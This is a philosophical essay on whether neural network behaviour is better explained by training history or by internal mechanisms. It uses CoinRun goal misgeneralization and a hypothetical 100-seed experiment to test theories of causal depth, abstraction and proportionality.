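# Causal depth of wide and narrow explanations of neural network behaviour

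## Wide and narrow explanations of what a network does

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An explanation of that behaviour is *wide* if it cites things outside the network, such as its training data, environments and rewards. It is *narrow* if it cites only the network's internal states and mechanisms, which consist of its learned numbers and the computation that uses them. These terms come from the philosophy of psychology, where philosophers have long argued over the same choice for people and animals. In *Causal Depth, Theoretical Appropriateness, and Individualism in Psychology*, the philosopher Robert A. Wilson (1994) proposed two criteria for comparing wide and narrow explanations. *Causal depth* is how far the behaviour would still have come about through the cited cause if other details had been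 different. *Theoretical appropriateness* is how well the level of the explanation matches the level at which we describe the behaviour.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents tended to run past it to the end of the level. A wide explanation of why such an agent runs right is that running right led to the coin in every training level, the coin brought reward, and training strengthened whatever led to reward. Running right earned nothing by itself, but *CoinRun* (2023) points out that "get the coin" and "go to the right" were equivalent as reward rules on those levels. A narrow explanation is that the numbers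 inside the network turn almost any picture of a level into a high probability of pressing the button for "right", wherever the coin is. Both explanations can be true of the same agent, so truth alone does not settle which is better.

### What training leaves behind

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point on a screen, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each button. The *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. *Training* runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result.

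Some training uses a *reward*, a score on what the network did, and the update makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how this also works over many steps of action in a software environment, where the reward depends on the outcome of the whole episode. In the usual set-up, the network never receives the reward as an input. The reward changes the weights and does not persist after that, so explaining a network's behaviour by its history is very different from explaining it by its present state. The training procedure also keeps information that the finished network lacks. Running statistics, and sometimes a store of earlier experience, carry over from one update to the next and affect that update without directly changing any output.

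Training also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the *seed* fixes these choices, so the same recipe with a different seed yields a network with different weights. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* mentions a weather-forecasting project whose researchers used several sets of seeds to obtain 32 networks.

*Deployment* is the use of a network after training, normally with its weights held fixed. A network's *deployment context* is the situation it then works in, including its input and instructions. Some systems keep a memory file, which they write for themselves and read at every start. Although the file records the past, it belongs to the context rather than the training history because it affects the network as text the network reads.

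### Individualism

*Individualism* is the view that psychological explanation should cite only states fixed by the individual's internal physical states. Wilson (1992), in *Individualism, Causal Powers, and Explanation*, describes two versions of it. Tyler Burge, a critic of the view, states it negatively, as the claim that no deep relation to the physical or social environment enters into what kind of mental state a person is in. Stephen Stich states it positively, as a principle of autonomy on which psychologists should study states that *supervene* on the current, internal, physical state of the organism, and history and environment matter only through their influence on that state.

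Facts of kind A supervene on facts of kind B when no two things can differ in A without differing in B. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because the picture cannot change unless at least one pixel changes. Individualism therefore requires psychology to give the same classification to perfect physical duplicates, which philosophers call doppelgängers, whatever their pasts and wherever they live. This is attractive because of the idea that people arrive at their mental states in many ways, but what they do next depends on the state and not on how they reached it.

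Neural networks allow an unusually clean version of the duplicate case. Two laboratories could each train a network on the same game, with the same network design and the same seed. In every training level, the coin is placed in front of the right-hand wall so that the character touches both at the same instant. The first laboratory's program awards one point for touching the coin. The second's awards one point for reaching the wall, and the coin has no effect on the score. Both programs therefore award points at the same moments. Since the seed fixes every random choice, the two networks receive the same pictures, take the same actions and undergo the same updates. On hardware that computes identically, they finish with identical weights.

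Now both laboratories move the coin to the middle of the level, and both agents run past it. This is a failure in the first laboratory, but the second agent is doing what its reward rule rewarded. "Its reward rule rewarded coins" is true of only one of the networks, though neither inspecting their weights nor testing their behaviour could tell them apart. So this property does not supervene on what is inside the network. An individualist about networks would say that both agents run to the right for the same reason, and would not see their different training histories as a problem for that view.

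I would not lean on the example too heavily, however.

The two networks received the same sequence of points. They differ only in the rule for awarding points, which determines what would have earned a point if the coin had been elsewhere. A wide explanation that cited only the actual sequence of pictures and points would be the same for both networks.

Frances Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) describes a more drastic case, in which a visual system like ours appears by random mutation in a world to which it is not adapted. The system would have no history of selection, and its internal states might not track depth or the orientation of surfaces there, but it would still compute the same mathematical function as ours. Egan concludes that a computational description of a mechanism is independent of its environment, although computing that function amounts to seeing only in some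 environments. The counterpart for neural networks is a network whose weights someone typed in by luck, and which match those of a trained network. A narrow explanation of the trained network would apply to it unchanged, but training could not explain its behaviour because it was never trained.

### Three things called wide

The word "wide" covers three different things in these debates: a past cause, a present circumstance, and the content of an internal state.

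Wilson gives the description "victim of the Hiroshima bombing" as an example of a past cause. Whether it applies to a person depends on their history, not on what they can now do. Yet the description supports causal generalisations, for instance about cancers and cell damage. An individualist can reply that the damaged cells are the actual cause, and that the historical description is only a first way to find the people who have them. Training history is a past cause of the same sort, and an individualist can likewise reply that the network's behaviour is caused by its current weights, which the rewards in training helped to shape.

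*Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism* (Wilson, 1993) uses a case from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle that shows how a thing's powers can depend on its present circumstances. A key has the power to open a particular door, but it loses that power if the lock is changed, even though the key itself stays the same. The deployment context can likewise change what a network does without changing its weights. For example, a language model can refuse a request under one set of instructions and grant it under another.

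The content of an internal state is what the state is about. In the standard thought experiment, Rex lives on a planet with water, and his molecular twin, T-Rex, lives on a planet with a different substance, "twater". Rex's thoughts are about water and T-Rex's are about twater, even though their brains match. Externalism is the view that content depends on surroundings in this way. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that if externalism is correct, an AI system's beliefs and similar attitudes probably depend on its environment as well as its internal computation. He also allows for "narrow content", which depends on internal states alone.

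The dispute over training and mechanism concerns past causes. Someone who says that an agent runs right because of its rewards makes no claim about what its internal states are about or about the level now on the screen. Past causes and present circumstances also differ in what one has to imagine changing. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish explanations that contrast the model with a different model from those that contrast it with the same model in other contexts. A different training history generally gives a different model, while a different deployment context leaves the model unchanged.

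### Where mechanistic interpretability stands

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by four conditions on its explanations:

- *Model-level*: the explanation concerns the network in isolation, without the surrounding software that samples its outputs or gives it tools.
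- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really there, as opposed to useful fictions that merely help someone predict the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step, from beginning to end.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show it to be wrong.

The model-level and causal-mechanistic conditions put the field on the narrow side. The model-level condition excludes most of the deployment context, and the causal chain runs from the network's input to its output, so it begins after training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built, and they trace the structure inside a network to regularities in its training data. But their definition excludes an explanation that cites only those regularities, because it would not be about the network in isolation.

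Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that model-level explanations are limited, because people interact with whole AI systems. They expect these explanations to be insufficient where the system around the model is complex, such as when several agents work together.

An explanation can be non-mechanistic without being wide, though. The narrow technical definition in *Mechanistic?* (2024) requires researchers to study the representations between input and output, so it excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs. But such tests don't examine training history either. Mechanistic explanations, meanwhile, often refer to *features*. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use this word both for a component inside the network and for the property of the input that the component represents. Calling a pattern of activity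 a "coin detector" states what the pattern is about, and an externalist will hold that this depends partly on the environment. Mechanistic explanations may therefore ascribe wide content even though the causes they cite are narrow.

Other methods for explaining AI differ in the kinds of cause they cite. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed four common types and observed that none of them covers external causes, which they define as circumstances that change the outcome without changing what the software represents. In their example, a self-driving car misreads a speed sign because of debris on its camera, drives too fast, hits a hidden bump and crashes. The bump is an external cause because it changed the outcome without changing how the software represented the road. They class training data separately, as a "representation cause". One of the four types of method estimates which training examples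 influenced a decision, for instance by approximating the effect of removing one, and so gives a wide explanation by past cause. Another type, feature attribution, picks out the parts of the current input that most influenced the output, and so cites a present circumstance.

### Criteria from another field

A narrow, accurate explanation is not necessarily a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), considers the complete record of a network's computation on a given input. Every network has such a record, and it meets all four conditions, but it is too long and gives too little insight to be a good explanation. A wide explanation can also be true but uninformative, since "training produced it" applies to nearly everything a trained network does. Choosing a good explanation, wide or narrow, therefore requires a further standard.

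Wilson devised his two criteria to compare wide and narrow explanations in the philosophy of psychology, where he used them to argue that wide explanations sometimes have more explanatory power. No published work appears to apply both criteria to neural networks. The closest is Buijsman (2022), *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI). Buijsman takes an explanation to be a generalisation that shows what would have happened if things had been different, and counts it as deeper when its variables are more abstract, its scope is broader or its accuracy is higher. This resembles causal depth, but his generalisations relate an algorithm's inputs to its outputs and do not compare its training with its mechanism. Verdicts on networks by Wilson's criteria therefore have to be worked out from the criteria themselves, and they are only as secure as the interpretation of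 the criteria and the experiments they rely on.

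## Causal depth

A cause is deep, in Wilson's sense, if the behaviour did not depend on the particular way the cause produced it. Wilson (1995), in *The causal depth and theoretical appropriateness of wide psychology*, calls depth an aspect of explanatory power, and claims that people prefer deeper explanations, other things being equal, and that they should. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, finds essentially the same view in earlier work by Alan Garfinkel (1981) and in Jackson and Pettit (1992), *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*. On this view, if an outcome would still have occurred had the details of how it came about been different, a good explanation should mention what made the outcome secure.

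In Garfinkel's example, a fox eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the rabbit came within reach of that fox, and another is that there were many foxes around. If the rabbit had taken a different path, it would have avoided that fox, but another fox would probably have caught it, so the number of foxes is the deeper cause. Jackson and Pettit describe a sealed glass that cracks while someone heats water in it. A certain molecule hit the glass and cracked it, but if that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the glass, because the water was boiling. They also describe a conductor who is annoyed because Bob coughed, although anyone else's cough would have annoyed him just as much.

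*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* collects these cases along with several others, but they are less alike than they look. The boiling of the water consists of the movements of its molecules, and "someone coughed" is a vaguer report of Bob's cough. The large number of foxes made a fatal meeting likely, but it neither consists of the meeting that occurred nor vaguely describes it. A training history is like the foxes in this respect. It produced the finished network's weights, but it neither consists of them nor loosely describes them.

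### Spare causes

An outcome can also be secure for reasons unrelated to why it happened. Suppose a man with a hammer stood by the glass, ready to break it if the water didn't. The glass would then have cracked even without the boiling, but the man did nothing, so he isn't part of the explanation. Weslake calls this a backup cause, and it is a problem for any account of depth based only on whether the outcome would still have occurred.

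Jackson and Pettit's answer borrows from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give information about its actual causal history. The security of the outcome counts only if it is "grounded in the nature of the actual [causal] history". The water did boil, and its boiling is why another molecule would have cracked the glass, whereas the man's readiness with the hammer played no part in the actual cracking. The words "through the cited cause" in the definition of causal depth impose the same requirement.

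A game-playing agent could have a counterpart to the hammer, such as a short script between the network and the game that presses "right" whenever the network fails to choose a button. The script makes a run to the right more secure, but it does not explain any run in which the network pressed the button itself.

The case is less clear when a laboratory tests every finished network, discards those that lack some behaviour, and trains again with a new seed. Every network it releases will show the behaviour. The test is part of each one's actual history, but if the first network passed, no retraining took place. Jackson and Pettit's condition does not obviously settle whether the laboratory's policy explains what that network does or only why the laboratory has a network that behaves that way.

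### One hundred training runs

A hypothetical experiment shows how to compare the depth of a training recipe with that of a mechanism. A laboratory trains 100 CoinRun agents with the same recipe (levels, reward rule, network design and learning procedure), changing only the seed. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end. After training, the laboratory moves the coin and records whether each agent runs past it.

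When the researchers look inside the networks, they find three mechanisms. M1 outputs "right" for almost any image. M2 locates the wall at the end of the level and moves the agent towards it. M3 locates the coin, so agents with M3 collect it wherever it is. The laboratory then trains another 100 agents, this time putting the coin in a random place in each training level.

| Group of agents | Agents | Agents that run past the coin |
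|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, learned M1 | 60 | 60 |
| Original recipe, learned M2 | 36 | 36 |
| Original recipe, learned M3 | 4 | 0 |
| Original recipe, all | 100 | 96 |
| Changed recipe, all | 100 | 5 |

When one of the 60 agents with M1 runs past the coin, it does so because of the recipe (the wide explanation) and because of M1 (the narrow explanation). Both explanations are true. Going by these figures, if the seed had been different, there is a 96 in 100 chance that the recipe would still have led to the behaviour. The chance that M1 would have led to it is only 60 in 100, because in another 36 runs the agent runs past the coin without M1. The recipe is therefore the deeper cause across different seeds.

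The result is similar if one asks what happens without each cause. Forty of the runs with the original recipe lack M1, and 36 of those 40 agents, or 90%, still run past the coin. With the changed recipe only 5% do. As differences in probability:

P(behaviour given M1) − P(behaviour given no M1) = 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10

P(behaviour given the original recipe) − P(behaviour given the changed recipe) = 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91

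The recipe also passes Jackson and Pettit's test. It produced this agent, and it would probably have produced M2 in the agent if it had not produced M1. M2 never operated in this agent, so citing it would be like citing the man with the hammer.

Random seeds suit this kind of comparison unusually well because nobody has to judge which alternatives are close enough to the actual case to matter, as they would with foxes or molecules. Seed 18 is no more like seed 17 than seed 5,000 is, so it is reasonable to count all seeds equally. The share of runs that show the behaviour then gives a direct estimate of how secure it was.

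A defender of the narrow explanation could choose a different range of variation, holding M1 fixed while everything else about the training varies. All 60 agents with M1 run past the coin, and a network with M1 would do so even if a different recipe had produced it. On this test M1 scores 100% and the recipe scores 96%. These figures are correct, but they only show that M1 is enough to produce the behaviour, which nobody doubted. In Garfinkel's example, likewise, the fox was clearly able to kill the rabbit, and his point was about what would have happened if the rabbit had never met that fox. Still, the definition of causal depth doesn't forbid holding M1 fixed, so a claim about depth is incomplete without a range of variation.

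M1 and M2 both steer the agent to the end of the level regardless of the coin, and a more damaging reply is that a narrow explanation could cite this shared feature instead of M1. The feature is present in 96 of the 100 agents, and none of the other four shows the behaviour, so it is at least as secure as the recipe. M1 is therefore shallower than the recipe because it is so specific, not because it lies inside the network. The shared feature may just be the behaviour under another name, or another way of saying "M1 or M2", but that would be a problem with the explanation's level, which is a matter of theoretical appropriateness rather than causal depth.

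The example also provides little evidence about how reward in particular affected the behaviour. The changed recipe moved the coin but kept the same reward rule, since touching the coin earned the points in both recipes. To find out how much the behaviour depended on the reward rule, the laboratory would have to change that rule and keep the levels the same.

### Invariance under intervention

Explanations can predict equally well and still differ in depth. Weslake imagines three ways of deriving the planets' present positions from their earlier ones: using Newton's laws of motion, using Kepler's laws, and using only the rule that whenever the planets are in those earlier positions, they later reach the present ones. All three derivations are sound, but hardly anyone would call the third deep.

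Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, try to say what the difference is. They treat an explanation as having two parts. There are the actual values of some variables, and there is a generalisation that relates those variables to the outcome:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = y

In one of their examples, the height of a plant (Y) depends on how much water (X₁) and fertiliser (X₂) it receives, according to the formula Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is far from a law of nature, but it is still explanatory if giving the plant more water would have changed its height by roughly the amount the formula gives. The change in watering has to be an *intervention*, meaning that it affects the height only through the amount of water. A generalisation is *invariant* under an intervention if it still holds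 afterwards, and more invariant generalisations give deeper explanations.

Hitchcock and Woodward's account is a rival to causal depth rather than a refinement of it. A cause is deep in Wilson's sense only if the outcome would stay the same when the details change. Hitchcock and Woodward instead require the relationship between cause and outcome to hold under interventions, some of which must change the outcome. If the plant would have reached the same height with any amount of water, the watering does not explain its height.

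They list seven ways in which one generalisation can be more invariant than another. Three of these matter most for trained networks, and the labels are Weslake's:

- *Robustness*: the generalisation holds under a wider range of interventions. Newton's laws are accurate only at speeds far below that of light, while the corrected laws of special relativity also hold at high speeds.
- *Insensitivity*: it holds under more ways of carrying out an intervention. The plant formula does badly here, because the same total amount of water has a very different effect if it all arrives on the last day of the growing season.
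- *Portability*: it holds under a wider range of background conditions. Galileo's law of falling bodies fails on Mars. Newton's laws work there because they include the mass and radius of the planet as variables.

Portability alone does not make a generalisation explanatory. Any true generalisation about a plant will still hold if the price of tea in China changes. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore count portability towards depth only where the better generalisation adds a variable that the outcome depends on, as Newton's laws do with the mass of the planet. They think this may be the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

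The wide generalisation relates the recipe to the behaviour. In the 100 runs, 96% of agents run past the coin with the original recipe and 5% with the changed one. The narrow generalisation relates the mechanism to the behaviour. Agents with M1 or M2 run past the coin, and agents with M3 do not. Both generalisations are explanatory by this standard, because changing the recipe would probably change what the agent does, and so would replacing M1 with M3.

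But the recipe no longer looks deeper. The link between mechanism and behaviour doesn't depend on how the mechanism arose, since an agent would run right whether it learned M1 or someone copied M1's weights into it. That link also holds for every seed, whereas the recipe fails to produce the behaviour with four seeds in 100. If the wide generalisation is about the rate of the behaviour and not about single agents, those four are not exceptions to it. Robustness is difficult to compare because Hitchcock and Woodward define it for two generalisations that share a variable, and these two share none. Three mechanisms are therefore not, in any obvious sense, a wider range than two recipes.

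The verdict changes because the narrow generalisation covers M2 and M3 as well as M1. The 36 agents with M2 counted against the narrow explanation when the question was whether the behaviour would have come about through M1, but they are evidence for the narrow generalisation.

The wide generalisation also rests on only two recipes, with the coin always at the right or always in a random place. The example leaves open what would happen if the coin were somewhere else in one training level out of 50. Hitchcock and Woodward want a generalisation to hold for values close to the actual ones, and they compare a rule that fits only isolated values to a broken watch that is right twice a day. To find out, the laboratory would need a series of recipes with the coin moved in more and more of the levels.

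Hitchcock and Woodward prefer to make dependence explicit, so they might favour a generalisation that combines wide and narrow explanation. It would state the chance of each mechanism under a given recipe (60%, 36% and 4% for the original one) and then what each mechanism does. A researcher could use it to work out the effect of changing the recipe or of altering the finished network. It would also have drawbacks, because they think depth has more than one dimension. In their view, older institutional economics often describes particular firms accurately but explains little, while the modern theory of industrial organisation explains more but loses such detail.

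### What a complete description already contains

Weslake thinks it is a mistake to say that a high-level explanation is deeper because it carries information about what would have happened under different conditions. He discusses Woodward's example of a gas that spreads out when someone withdraws the piston from its cylinder, while a heat source keeps its temperature constant. One could explain the new pressure by following roughly 10²³ molecules from collision to collision, or by using the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V to the amount of gas n, a constant R and the temperature T. Woodward claims that the molecular explanation does not show when the pressure would have been different.

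But the molecular explanation includes the laws of molecular motion as well as the molecules' actual paths, and anyone can apply those laws to other starting positions. Woodward does this in his own case for the gas law, which depends on the fact that almost all the molecular arrangements that fit the initial pressure, temperature and volume lead to the same final pressure. So the molecular explanation does contain the information, even if no human could extract it. Weslake makes the same reply to Jackson and Pettit. If the actual history of the glass made its cracking secure, then a complete physical description of that history contains this fact.

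If the low-level explanation were restricted to a sequence of events, with no laws, the high-level explanation would add something. Weslake calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because the explanations that physicists give include laws. Measuring depth by invariance raises a related problem, because the laws of fundamental physics hold under every physically possible change, so explanations that use them would always be the deepest. Weslake adds that Hitchcock and Woodward never claimed that invariance was the only kind of depth.

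How far the objection applies to networks depends on what the low-level explanation covers. The complete arithmetic of one agent with M1 is enough to work out what the agent would do with any other picture or set of weights, including the weights of the 36 agents with M2, but not which weights a different seed would have produced. That depends on the recipe, which is not in the network. A narrow explanation therefore lacks the figure of 96 in 100, however complete it is.

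Someone who also had the training program, the levels and the reward rule could recover the figure by rerunning the program with other seeds. That explanation would be fully low-level, but it would be wide, because it would cite things outside the network. Weslake's objection counts against the claim that high-level explanations contain counterfactual information that complete low-level ones lack, but not against the claim that wide explanations contain information that narrow ones lack. Narrow explanations lack that information because they leave out things outside the network, not because of their level. The two disputes are easy to confuse because most standard examples of depth contrast a high level with a low one.

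### Abstraction

Weslake believes that other sciences can sometimes explain more deeply than fundamental physics. He proposes looking at *abstraction*, the extent to which a whole explanation applies to a range of possible situations, instead of the generality of the laws in it. The ideal gas law holds in fewer situations than the laws of mechanics do. But once the actual values are filled in, the gas-law explanation fits an enormous number of molecular arrangements, while the molecular explanation fits exactly one.

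There is no way to put a number on this, he thinks, because an explanation will typically apply to infinitely many possible systems. Still, one explanation is more abstract than another if two conditions hold:

1. Every possible situation in which the lower-level explanation applies is one in which the higher-level explanation applies.
2. There are possible situations in which the higher-level explanation applies and the lower-level one does not.

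The situations need only be possible, not actual. Weslake considers two neural mechanisms, one common and one rare, that answer the same range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The two are presumably equally abstract, regardless of how often each occurs. By the same reasoning, it does not matter that 60 agents learned M1 and only 36 learned M2.

Abstraction ranks neither the recipe nor M1 above the other, because each can explain agents that the other cannot. The recipe explains the 36 agents with M2, which lack M1. The narrow explanation would apply to agents with M1 that did not come from the recipe. A person could type in the weights of such an agent, or a different recipe could produce them, and some of the five agents from the changed recipe might have M1. The wide explanation would not apply to these agents, so the recipe fails the first condition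 for ranking above M1. It meets both conditions only within the 100 runs, where all 60 agents with M1 came from the recipe.

Weslake expects his conditions to hold where higher-level facts supervene on lower-level ones and could be realised by many different lower-level arrangements, as with the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules. A network's history does not supervene on its weights, since the two laboratories rewarded different things and finished with identical networks. An explanation that cites the actual history will therefore fail the first condition whenever the mechanism could have arisen from another history.

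Weslake accepts that his conditions cannot rank some pairs of explanations. He accepts an example from the philosopher of science Angela Potochnik, in which a genetic explanation of how a trait evolved ignores the phenotype (the organism's observable characteristics) and a phenotypic explanation ignores the genes, so the two are abstract in different ways. The explanations that cite the recipe and M1 seem to differ in the same way. The wide explanation leaves out which mechanism the agent learned, and the narrow one leaves out how the agent came to have it. The conditions do rank some narrow explanations against each other. They place the feature that M1 and M2 share above M1, because every agent with M1 has the feature and so do agents with M2.

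Weslake's central argument for treating abstraction as an explanatory virtue is that doing so best explains why higher-level explanations are sometimes deeper. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* objects that this is circular, since a reductionist denies that higher-level explanations are ever deeper and so has nothing to explain. The objection seems right about that argument, but Weslake also appeals to scientific practice, for example to the chemist Roald Hoffmann's claim that general, less accurate models can aid understanding in a way that precise computations do not. A reductionist could answer that this is because chemists are easily overwhelmed by detail, not because the general models provide deeper explanations.

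Leaving out details does not always improve an explanation. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems better than "Socrates died because he drank poison". *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* accounts for both kinds of case by dividing an explanation into a *basis*, which states what happened, and a *link*, a conditional that connects this to the outcome. Both parts are better when they are more informative, but a basis becomes more informative with more detail, while a conditional becomes more informative when its "if" clause is less specific. The best explanation of the conductor's mood is therefore that Bob coughed, and that if anyone coughs the conductor is annoyed.

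The matching explanation of the agent would be that it has M1, and that any agent with M1 or M2 runs past the coin. On this view, the 36 agents with M2 are a reason to widen the link to include M2, but not to stop mentioning M1. The recipe is harder to place because the argument compares explanations that predict the event with the same probability, whereas in this example M1 makes the behaviour certain and the recipe makes it only 96% likely. Someone would have to care enough about what happens with other seeds to accept the lower probability and prefer the recipe, and a developer about to train the next agent has good reason to do so.

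## Theoretical appropriateness

An explanation is theoretically appropriate if it is at the same level as our description of the behaviour. Someone who asks why a driver braked wants to hear about the child in the road, not about calcium in the driver's muscle cells, although both helped cause the braking. In his doctoral dissertation, *Individualism, Psychological Explanation, and Mental Representation*, Wilson uses appropriateness and causal depth as the basis for two constraints on good causal explanations.

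Wilson and Keil (1998), in *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation*, give a reason why the level of an explanation should matter. They assume that the world is divided into clusters with their own kinds of pattern, and that an explanation needs a structure that suits its cluster. A theory of how the agent behind mad cow disease works can therefore stop well above the level of particle physics and need not be "exhaustively deep", a phrase they use citing Wilson's earlier work. "Deep" here means going down through the levels, which is different from causal depth.

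An explanation can be causally deep and still be at the wrong level. Suppose all 100 CoinRun agents in the hypothetical experiment had finished training with identical weights, whatever the seed. Across seeds, the full list of weights would then be as deep a cause of running past the coin as the training recipe. It would still explain the behaviour poorly, because it would contain a vast number of irrelevant details. By contrast, "The agent locates the wall and moves towards it" (M2) is at about the right level but is shallow, since only 36 of the 100 agents learned it.

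### Too much detail

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's standard example is a square peg, one inch on each side, that will not go through a round hole one inch across. The widest part of the peg is its diagonal, which is √2 or about 1.41 inches. A rigid square peg with sides of length s fits through a round hole of diameter d only if

s√2 ≤ d

so this peg would have needed sides of about 0.71 inches or less. In principle, a physicist could instead list the position of every particle in the peg and the board and calculate that the peg will not pass. That explanation would be true, but almost everything in it is irrelevant. A peg with the same shape and a different arrangement of particles would have stuck as well, and so would a steel peg in place of a wooden one.

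The shortest or highest-level explanation is not always the best, though. "The peg is square" leaves out the peg's size, and a half-inch square peg would go through.

Putnam defended the geometrical explanation for its generality, since it covers pegs and holes of many materials. Franklin-Hall, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, notes a widespread suspicion that generality has no explanatory value of its own and is only a by-product of citing the right causes. She adds that the most general patterns may turn out to be the laws of physics, in which case generality would favour the explanation in terms of particles. Both points are compatible with the peg example if the geometrical explanation is better because it identifies what stopped the peg, and is general as a result.

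### "It does this because it was rewarded"

The opposite fault is to give an explanation that would fit almost any behaviour. In the CoinRun example, touching the coin earned points under both the original recipe and the changed one, so "It was rewarded" is true of all 200 agents, not only the 101 that run past the coin.

Adding "for doing this" makes the explanation more specific but false here, because the agent earned nothing for running right in itself. The useful explanation is that the agent earned points for touching a coin that was always at the right-hand end. This distinguishes the two recipes and is about as specific as the behaviour we want to explain. The short explanation failed because it left out how the reward related to the layout of the game levels, not because "reward" was at the wrong level of explanation.

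### Proportionality

*Proportionality* is the requirement that a cause be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. It is narrower than theoretical appropriateness, since it concerns how much detail a cause contains and not which science's vocabulary it belongs to. But it is more precise, and philosophers have worked out its problems in detail.

The usual example, from Stephen Yablo, is a pigeon that a trainer has conditioned to peck at red things and nothing else. The trainer shows it something scarlet, and it pecks. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, compares several ways to set up the explanation. Each treats the cause as a variable, with one value for what happened and at least one for what might have happened instead. In the example, the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food.

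| Cause cited | Alternative | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Any other colour | Implies, falsely, that the pigeon would have ignored crimson |
| Scarlet | Every other shade, listed separately | Draws distinctions that make no difference to the pecking |
| Scarlet | Cyan | Accurate, but leaves open what happens with all other shades |
| Red | Any other colour | None, intuitively |
| Red, or tickling, or food | None of these | Does not identify what set the pigeon off |

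Under James Woodward's principle of proportionality, an explanation should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and no other information. "Scarlet rather than any other colour" fails the first requirement, and the list of shades fails the second.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that the proportionality principle does not pick out the right level of explanation. Interventionists such as Woodward explain an event by what would have changed it, and they allow almost anything with at least two possible values to serve as a variable. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have been safe at 20 mph. One explanation contrasts exactly 50 mph with exactly 20 mph, and another contrasts speeds above 30 mph with speeds of 30 mph or less. Most people prefer the second, but the first also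 satisfies the wording of the principle, because switching between the two speeds changes whether the car crashes. In the same way, "scarlet rather than cyan" satisfies it as an explanation of why a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecked.

Requiring explanations to be complete does not solve the problem. A complete explanation covers every circumstance that would have produced the effect and every circumstance that would not. By this standard "red" is better than "scarlet rather than cyan", but "red, or tickling, or food" is better than "red". The best explanation of almost any event would then be a long list of the ways it could have come about, together with the information that at least one of them occurred. Franklin-Hall also considers weighing completeness against the stability of the causal relationship, and argues that this still does not yield the explanations scientists actually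 give. She thinks interventionists need a substantive restriction on what counts as a good variable, and that other causal theories of explanation face some version of the same problem.

Blanchard replies that Franklin-Hall misread the demand for completeness. For interventionists, the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have made the outcome different. An explanation should be abstract enough to cover how the outcome depends on the factors it cites, but specific enough to show which factors someone could have changed. "Red" does both, since changing the colour would have prevented the peck. From "red, or tickling, or food", we know only that removing whatever was present would have prevented the peck, not whether to change the colour, stop the tickling or take away the food.

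Blanchard's standard seems right about what is wrong with the long list, but it is less clear that the standard removes the need for restrictions on variables. It requires an explanation to be complete about the factors it cites, so someone has to decide what counts as one factor. Colour seems to count as one and colour-or-tickling does not, but this is close to the judgement that Franklin-Hall wanted interventionists to justify.

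### Joining causes with "or"

The narrow explanation in the CoinRun example has the same difficulty if a defender widens M1 (press "right" for almost any picture) to "M1 or M2". Under Weslake's conditions for abstraction, this change improves the explanation, but so does adding any further mechanism with "or".

One way to block the trick is to ban redundant parts, meaning parts that can be removed from an explanation without loss. If the agent has M1, then M2 is redundant in "M1 or M2", because M1 alone is enough to produce the run. Likewise, the tickling and the food are redundant if the trainer only showed the pigeon something scarlet.

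However, the ban needs careful wording. To be red is to be scarlet or crimson or some other shade of red, and the other shades are as redundant on this occasion as the food. A ban on every explanation that could be rewritten with "or" would therefore force every explanation to cite the most specific cause. Limiting the ban to explanations that contain the word "or" would make it depend on whether a language has a single word for the group. The ban works only if there is an independent reason to treat the shades of red as one kind, such as the pigeon's training having made it respond to them all in the same way.

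The question is therefore whether M1 and M2 have something in common besides their result. Blanchard describes a case from Shapiro and Sober in which a variable Y is 6 whenever X is either 3 or 22. If X was 3, saying that Y is 6 because X was "3 or 22" seems no better than saying it is 6 because X was 3. M1 and M2 would be like 3 and 22 if they were unrelated computations that both happened to send the agent right. They would be more like shades of red if, in both, no information about the coin's position reached the part of the network that chooses the button. Researchers could test for this shared feature by altering the internal signals, and if they found it, "M1 or M2" would be more than a list of two computations.

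Whether a list is a good answer also depends on whether the question is about a single event or a general pattern. Blanchard limits his argument to single events, and he accepts that a list is a good answer to "Why do pigeons peck?" Likewise, "M1 or M2" is a reasonable answer to why agents from this recipe run past the coin, but a worse answer to why this particular agent did so.

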